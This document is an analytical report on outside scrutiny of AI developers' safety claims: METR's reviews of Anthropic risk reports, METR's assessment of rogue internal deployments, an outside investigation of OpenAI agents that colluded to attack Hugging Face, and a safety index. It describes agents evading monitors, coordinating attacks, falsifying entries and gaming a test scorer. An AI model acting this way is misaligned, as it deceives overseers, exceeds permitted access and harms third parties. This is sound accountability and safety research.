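The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR criticized in detail two months later.

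One of Anthropic's experiments measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. The model did worryingly well, but Anthropic then told METR in private correspondence that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth and slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

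Anthropic revised the report in response and sent METR a new version on 3 March. In its second review, also titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main way a model might acquire dangerous goals, when METR thought other stages of training could produce them too. The second was that METR wanted a clearer statement of the abilities that sabotage would require. With both issues gone, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals.

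Both major objections still applied to the later version, which isn't surprising, because Anthropic had less than three weeks between versions. That is long enough to tighten an argument, but probably not to work out how often a model recognises a test and how that changes its behaviour.

### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic also published the first *Risk Report* (2026) under its rewritten safety policy, covering several dangers. METR reviewed one section, on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to) the point of being able to fully automate" research in key fields, and concluded that the risk was very low. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields because it understood AI research best.

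Anthropic's usual tests could no longer support this claim because the model scored near the top of most of them, so the company relied mainly on the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey at length. METR had received the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from the company's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

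In the most important question, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and to the software that lets it work in steps. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met this threshold. The answers had changed along the way:

| Answer | At first | After Anthropic's follow-up |
|---|---|---|
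| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had contacted the five people whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) called this miscount a significant issue, the only one it found with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

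Anthropic contacted only the people who had given worrying answers, so the follow-up could move the total in only one direction. It is reasonable to contact people who may have misread a question, but some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misread it too. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form. It had no particular reason to suspect strong pressure in this case, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations, and it rated this a minor issue.

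A more serious problem was that the most reassuring answer available, "unlikely", covered too wide a range of probabilities. An employee would choose it whether they thought the chance that the model could do the job was 1% or 45%. Even if all 16 had chosen it without any prompting, the result would have been compatible with nearly even odds. Anthropic needed evidence that the risk was very low, and no set of answers to this question could have provided it. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

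The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these issues minor, along with the small number of respondents, 16. If one employee in ten had seen the model do something alarming, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time, since 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.19.

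METR also doubted that the employees could judge this question well. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was even more sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools, particularly from people who had not used the model for long. People who are bad at judging a model can overrate it as easily as underrate it, so the survey is a weak basis for confidence either way.

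Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research. METR's other main objection, which didn't depend on the survey's flaws, was that AI could speed up research enormously before reaching that point. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a study takes ten weeks. People spend one week choosing the question and judging the answer, and nine weeks writing code, running experiments and analysing data. If AI cuts the nine weeks to one, the study takes two weeks, and the laboratory works five times as fast. The research isn't fully automated, because people still make every important decision. In practice the gain might be smaller, since experiments need computing power and faster analysis doesn't add any.

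A gain far below fivefold would matter because Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A model could cross that threshold even while Anthropic truthfully reported that the model was far from full automation.

Anthropic has a partial answer, because the survey asked about something easier than full automation. An entry-level researcher presumably spends much of their time carrying out other people's ideas, so a model that did all of that work would probably have counted as one. A confident "no" from the staff would therefore have addressed much of METR's example, but the survey couldn't produce one.

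METR also questioned the use of AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated early, but Anthropic gave no argument for this. METR said it lacked the expertise in fields such as biology to settle the matter, and it marked itself "uncertain" on whether Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities was enough to call the risk low.

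METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

Those months of public use after the release are good evidence that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but Anthropic did not have them in February, so they can't show that its judgement was justified at the time. This kind of evidence also doesn't exist for a model that a company uses only internally, and internal use is where automated AI research would probably happen first.

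The verdict also reveals a weakness in the grades, which depend partly on evidence from outside the argument. METR explained that, without this evidence, it would have asked for much more information and upgraded some issues to critical if the answers were unsatisfactory. The survey would have been just as bad in either case. A reader who sees no critical issues might assume that the argument was nearly good enough, when METR thought it failed and knew from the outside evidence that the conclusion was true.

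### Redactions, vetoes and duplicate reviews

Before publishing a risk report, Anthropic removes commercially sensitive information and details that could help people misuse a model. METR reads both the public and unredacted versions, so it can tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing, which other readers can't. It comments on how much the company removed, whether the stated reasons are accurate, whether the company fairly weighed them against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any missing passage bears on METR's disagreements.

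In the pilot, METR found the redactions small and justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise one of them. Part of the case for Opus 4 was that it wasn't dramatically more capable than earlier models, a claim that depended on a confidential estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train it. The final public report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR such an estimate. METR couldn't verify the figure directly, so readers learned only that an outsider had seen it and found it plausible enough to rely on.

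Anthropic redacted five passages from the Opus 4.6 report. METR thought that publishing them would have some downside for the company and tell the public little about the risk, although some of the information in one passage could have been released with little downside. Anthropic had justified one redaction on public safety grounds, and METR thought the stated justification should also mention the company's operational security.

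METR's comments on redactions cover only text that was written and then removed. The section on automated research had no redactions, yet it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey itself. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A developer could therefore avoid comments on its redactions by leaving material out of the report from the start.

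Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. A nondisclosure agreement let the company check each review for confidential information. This check led to no changes in the pilot review, and METR reworded one minor point about Opus 4.6 to reveal less about how the model differed from its predecessor. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. METR wants to end that right and limit the company to redactions. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. This protects reasonably well against suppression but less well against subtler pressure, since a reviewer that hopes to be invited back may soften its wording without being asked.

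METR produced two versions of each 2026 review, one of the report it originally received and one that accounts for Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends the first, because it represents METR's view of the report as Anthropic first wrote it. In the pilot, Anthropic fixed problems before publication, and METR's published review gave only the number of problems, so readers couldn't see which mistakes the company had made. The 2026 reviews list each issue that METR removed and explain why. Readers can therefore see what outside review accomplished. They can also see how good Anthropic's work was before that review, which matters if the next report gets none.

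METR wrote the second versions of its reviews before Anthropic had published its revisions, so they describe a document the public could not yet read. In May, METR expected Anthropic to correct the count of survey answers and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in the survey question. It promised a further review if the public text differed in any important way.

### What the developer's argument leaves out

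A reviewer who follows a developer's argument may never look at what the developer omitted. METR acknowledged this when it published the pilot review. It distinguished its work from a full third-party assessment, in which the outside reviewer makes its own argument about the risk. It also acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game them.

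Still, METR found several omissions. A careful reader can notice when an argument lacks a step that its conclusion needs. One omission was the speed-up of research before full automation. METR found another by comparing Anthropic's two sabotage reports. One condition for Anthropic's conclusion in 2025 was that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, since a model might find more chances for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report left out this condition, and METR argued that it should be restored.

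Missing facts are harder for reviewers to find, because a company can truthfully report that it has seen no serious incidents when it has hardly looked for them. After the pilot, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers. Even a skilled reviewer can't learn from a report about activity that the company didn't monitor. In 2026, METR recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it.

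The developer also decides which models and dangers the argument covers. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In *joanv's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, joanv pointed out that Anthropic had made an early version of Mythos available to its own staff on 24 February, which joanv believed was also the day it published the Risk Report. joanv asked whether the report should have mentioned it, which doesn't establish that Anthropic broke a rule. Anthropic published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos on 7 April, but METR was still reviewing the argument about Opus 4.6 at the time. The public would have learned nothing about the company's strongest model from that review, even if it had been flawless.

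METR similarly judged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising for misalignment risk than reports on one model at the time of its release. By then, METR had published its own risk report covering four developers.

METR does not seem to have reviewed Anthropic's later risk documents. Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company rated its own safety worse than it had in February. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report. He wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at minimum request one next time.

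## Two assessments in which outsiders gathered the evidence

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it could ask for more evidence, but it was still evaluating an argument that Anthropic had written. In two other projects in 2026, outsiders collected evidence and drew their own conclusions. In the first, METR assessed four companies that agreed to take part. In the second, three researchers investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into another company's systems.

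### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, examines AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks), particularly those that developers run inside their own companies. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a group could withstand the company's security and monitoring.

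Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought. The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March. The companies also told METR what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It also used published research and the results of a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic, in which people acted as attackers to look for weaknesses. It then wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which confidential facts it could publish, and wrote a public report about all four.

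METR assessed the models a company was using at the time, whether or not the company planned to release them. This closes the gap left by METR's review of the Opus 4.6 argument, as long as the company reveals its strongest model.

METR's argument considers means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case. Means are the harmful actions the agents are capable of, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so a company can prevent it by removing any one. Suppose the agents at Larkfield, the invented developer, are skilled enough to set up copies of themselves on a spare server, and sometimes ignore instructions in order to finish a task. The attempt fails if Larkfield monitors every server, but if it monitors only half of them, the agents have an opportunity, and nobody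 outside the company could know this without asking about the servers.

METR could cite actual behaviour as evidence of motive. It documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected such deployments to become much more robust in the coming months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

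METR concluded only that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, and it gave no probability that they would. A small rogue deployment that staff notice and shut down the next morning might do no damage. The finding is worrying mainly because agents are expected to get better at exploiting the same weakness in monitoring.

### What the four companies could withhold

None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes in response. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and listed the reasons.

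Any company could leave the pilot without explanation until it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not tell anyone it had left. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

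Each of these choices is reasonable in a first attempt, but they all favour the companies. The right to leave silently is the most serious problem, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason to use it. If the worst of five companies had left, readers would have seen a report on only the other four and might have thought the industry safer than it was. METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and the main conclusion is not flattering to the companies. The choices are more likely to have affected the details that a critic of a particular company would want.

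METR did not have the same editorial freedom in its next evaluation for OpenAI, which covered GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, which METR (2026) published on 26 June. For this evaluation, OpenAI had updated its answers to key claims from the pilot's questionnaire.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

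OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done, and sources describe the team slightly differently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe themselves in METR's edition of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as two METR staff members and a Redwood Research staff member contracting with METR. Redwood, another AI safety nonprofit, published its own edition, in which Wijk and colleagues identify Ryan Greenblatt as Redwood's chief scientist. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) calls all three a METR team. These descriptions can all be true, but they give different impressions of how far Redwood, as an organisation, endorses the work.

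The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. The team had questions about the data, and OpenAI invited it back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August, making six days in all. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the researchers could study the agents' logs only in the offices, and stayed until 10 each night. Ajeya Cotra told the newspaper that they did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

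### Seven questions

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour.

METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically, investigate the worst ones in depth, and find out what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do the investigating, or at least review it. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of METR's topics: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of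 a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The period under review ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. After 13 July, agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems, which was also out of scope. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The Indian Express that this later episode was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Redwood's chief scientist was on the team, so Shlegeris had no obvious reason to belittle its work.

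On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* made similar complaints. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, which investigates plane crashes by law and doesn't need the airline's invitation. Another pointed out that OpenAI had at least let the researchers return twice when the first data proved insufficient. That counts in OpenAI's favour, but it concerns how well the team could answer the seven questions, which the company still chose.

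### 1,300 transcripts

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, each a record of everything one agent did and wrote in a run. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way overrepresents attackers and misses agents whose activity didn't match the search terms. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The team also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

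The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they checked for missing data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had held back a large share of the agents' transcripts, many messages would have had no matching transcript. The team concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity. The check is good because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's description of its own data, but it can't detect messages that agents sent somewhere else.

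Nobody could have read all of this in six days. Wijk and colleagues describe many transcripts as millions of tokens long, and a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each one, or about 31 years of full-time work for the whole collection.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) put Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. A more persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the rest. The team couldn't run that model because OpenAI had deactivated it, even for its own researchers.

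Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the attacking agents' reasoning often swayed it. One agent had sent a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository with an innocent-looking description. The AI that analysed the transcript didn't clearly explain that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI to check, it replied that the first might have overstated how bad the behaviour was, because other agents had approved it. The team saw no case of Sol lying in its analysis but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

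Asking more copies of the same model doesn't solve this problem, because they may all wrongly judge the same behaviour acceptable. Using a model from another developer would have helped, and a LessWrong reader asked whether the terms allowed that. A credulous model also seems likely to miss misconduct more often than it reports it falsely, so the team's reports of serious misconduct are more reliable than its findings that some kinds of misconduct were rare.

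METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free, and by the third visit OpenAI had increased the speed at which the team could use them tenfold. This access isn't income, and the investigation would have been impossible without it, but it meant the researchers relied on OpenAI for their tools as well as their evidence.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the agreement. The team's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. The researchers wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and admitted they worried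 that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

A LessWrong reader argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. That fairly describes the terms, which gave OpenAI control over the questions, the evidence and much of the wording. However, there is little sign that OpenAI controlled the answers, many of which were embarrassing.

### How the two accounts differ

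OpenAI released its own account the same day, 26 August. The outside team had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. The two accounts agree on the main events and on which model did most of the work, but they cover different things.

The two accounts differ most on why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI said that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes them as looking for models, datasets and solutions that might help with their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing answers was a secondary aim. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had a way to produce a correct answer for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked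 so that they could fool it.

The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If agents are looking for answers, a company can block access to the answers, but that would do little to stop agents that already have them from hiding how they got them.

The outside team also gave far more detail on how the agents behaved as a group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in, though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some deliberately ended their own runs to give the others information. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all apparently as small tests. The team's search missed some cases, so the true number is probably higher. Greenblatt added that the agents were usually trying to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be deceiving people on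 purpose.

OpenAI's account is much better on the weeks before the attack, which the outsiders barely examined. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI shut the server down, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in.

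OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, made this admission the centre of their story. But the decision of 27 June looks bad even without hindsight, because staff let a hacking test continue when they already knew that its agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought OpenAI's account contained too little self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture, and found the outsiders' report far more revealing. He is right about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own chronology is the better source on the company's behaviour, which matters most for judging its internal reviews.

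### Whether earlier reviews were adequate

METR's assessment of the four companies bears on their internal reviews only indirectly. If a company had concluded in March that its agents couldn't start even a small rogue deployment, it would have to explain why METR disagreed. But Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low could still be true, because most small rogue deployments would presumably fall far short of catastrophe.

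The group verdict also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Suppose three companies monitored nearly all their agents and the fourth monitored a tenth. If the finding were that internal agents plausibly had an opportunity, readers couldn't tell which company needed to change. The companies may have learned this from the private reports, in which case the public can't see the most useful part of the judgement.

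The July breach fits METR's forecast that the danger would grow within months, but it is an imperfect test of that forecast. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were running with permission, although much of what they did was unauthorised. METR also could not have assessed the final version of the main model, because some of the model's training took place in May or later.

An investigation after a failure can draw on how the safeguards performed, but a failure alone doesn't prove that the earlier review was bad. If 20 companies each correctly judged that they had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, there would still be about an 18% chance of at least one breach among them (1 − 0.99²⁰). A fair critic of the review needs to know what information the reviewers had and what they decided. The agreement excluded most of this from the outside investigation, so the strongest evidence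 against OpenAI's earlier judgements comes from OpenAI itself.

Two of the outsiders' findings do bear on those judgements. First, the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone, so a capability test that runs one agent at a time would underestimate what a group can do. Second, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, which it used to measure how dangerous its models were, lacked the check that the agents feared, so they could have received passing scores by cheating. A LessWrong reader also noted the team's estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. A score from such a test is poor evidence of a model's real ability, and a review that relied on it would be less reliable as a result.

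Despite the breach, OpenAI may have met the safeguard requirements in its Preparedness Framework if the research model behind most of the attack had not been rated Critical. For models below that rating, the requirements apply only before release, and OpenAI never planned to release this one.

Both assessments needed the company's consent, but refusing would have been harder after the breach. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and published its own technical timeline, which the investigators could compare with OpenAI's records. If agents damage only the systems of the company that runs them, there is no outside victim to disclose the incident or publish a separate account. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the July incident was unprecedented, because companies still choose whether to report such incidents.

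## Scorecards: the AI Safety Index and the scoring of safety frameworks

METR needed each company's consent for its *Frontier Risk Report* and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. People publish scorecards to make such comparisons, and they grade companies by name. They need nobody's permission because they work mainly from public documents, but they also see far less than METR did.

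The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' overall safety practices, as far as outsiders can see them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers only what companies promise in writing.

### How seven people grade nine companies

The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mainly AI. It published its first Index in November 2024, grading six companies, and its fourth in July 2026, grading nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral of France, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Staff chose them mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard on 11 April 2026, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for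 one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research.

Staff also choose the Index's 37 indicators, the specific practices and outcomes it covers, which are grouped into six domains. Risk assessment covers how a company tests its models for dangers and whether outsiders take part. Current harms includes results on public safety tests, serious incidents and military use. Safety frameworks covers published policies, and existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance covers legal structure and whistleblower protection, and information sharing covers openness and lobbying.

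The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers can follow a company over time. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are in the current harms domain, so a change in a company's grade there could reflect the new questions rather than a change in its conduct.

For the 2026 edition, staff collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from system cards, research papers, company policies, test results and news reports. On 20 April they also sent out a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began.

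Staff sort the evidence into grading sheets by indicator and company. For chemical and biological risks, the entry on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives the company's decision and reasons, and lists nine kinds of testing. The entry on Mistral Large 3 reads "Not Mentioned". The sheets also summarise relevant European, American and Chinese rules as background rather than a pass mark.

The sheets go to a panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Panellists read the evidence for the domains they know about and give each company one letter grade per domain, weighing the indicators as they see fit rather than scoring each one. They grade against an absolute standard, so all nine companies could pass or all nine could fail.

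The institute then converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. It averages the panellists' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. Each domain therefore counts equally, however many indicators it has. If a panellist weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would make up 1/24 of the final score, and each of the ten on information sharing would make up 1/60.

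### The grades of July 2026

Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta got 1.32, a D+, Z.ai got 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud got 0.87. Three companies failed: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). As in the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+.

The panel judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed. Anthropic was also the only company to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave. OpenAI did best on risk assessment because it tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with more varied outside testers. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. One panellist saw "gaping holes" in xAI's safety testing, including the lack of data on its models' ability to do AI research.

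Several criticisms applied to the whole industry. No company had run a trial to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. Most frameworks still described their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Panellists also objected to weakened commitments, including the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above a D+. One panellist called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and another argued that companies rely too much on reading a model's internal workings, since detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

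Some comments are harsher than the record supports. One panellist wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR had published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by the end of May. These weren't audits, but they are more than a minimal footprint. In the panellist's defence, the panel was grading the tests of Claude Opus 4.7, and METR had reviewed arguments about earlier models.

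### Grades for what companies disclose

An index that relies on public evidence favours companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this information.

The problem is worst for the lowest-ranked companies. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all failed on governance, largely because the panel had so little to read. Some panellists found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The institute partly addresses this with a survey that lets companies fill the gaps, and with background on Chinese law that explains why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises. An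 F is reasonable if the grade measures whether the public has grounds to trust a company, but it is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the company's models are, because nobody outside the company knows.

Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to reveal how the timing of its outside tests related to its own use of a model, and it admitted that some testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute criticized OpenAI for this and based a recommendation on it. The other eight companies may have done the same or worse, but they avoided the criticism because they didn't disclose their timing.

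The Index ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, and in the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't show that the panel misjudged its evidence, which ended on 3 June and concerned tests of GPT-5.5, a released model. An unreleased research model did most of the attacking. But the institute had also written that companies were leaving the risks of internal use largely unassessed. That finding is the most useful part of the Index, and readers who look only at the grades will miss it, though it was a much better guide to OpenAI's weak point than a C+.

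### Anthropic's score with and without existential safety

The choice of domains affects the final score, and anyone can check by how much. These are Anthropic's grades:

| Domain | Indicators | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
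| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The points for the six domains add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55, but Anthropic's published score is 2.66. The gap probably exists because the institute rounds letter grades down. It lists Anthropic's 2.66 as a C+, although that score is much closer to a B-. The domain averages are therefore probably a little higher than their letters suggest.

Without existential safety, the other five domains add up to 14.0, and the average rises to 2.80, a B-. Starting from the published score gives a similar result. Six domains averaging 2.66 add up to about 15.96, so if the hidden average for existential safety is between 1.3 and 1.7, the other five average between 2.85 and 2.93, which is still a B-.

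OpenAI would also rise, from a C to a C+ on the published figures, while Google DeepMind would stay at a C. The order of the top three wouldn't change, so the domain affects how good the leading company appears but not which company leads.

The institute included existential safety because it considers planning for such risks urgent and because the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Some readers will think this domain deserves far more than a sixth of the score, and others will think it deserves none. One strength of the Index is that it publishes the domain grades, so both groups can recalculate the score with their own weights.

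### The publisher and its panel

The institute has political aims, and its indicators reflect them. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could make its models very safe without doing either.

With even weighting, these two indicators would make up 1/30 of the final score, so a company could lose at most about 0.14 points on them. That is small, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. The report lists OpenAI's grade inconsistently, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

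The Future of Life Institute has more influence through its choice of panellists. It says that it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they alone decide the grades. That answers concerns about financial conflicts better than concerns about the panellists' outlook. In remarks published with the grades, panellist David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Russell said that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was "demonstrably unsafe". This goes further than the evidence, because dropping a promise to pause leaves a company free to release an unsafe model but doesn't show that it plans to.

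The panel's alarm may well be justified, but if panellists hold similar views before they see the evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven people who started with different views. The institute acknowledges that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements, and says it tries to vary their expertise and home countries.

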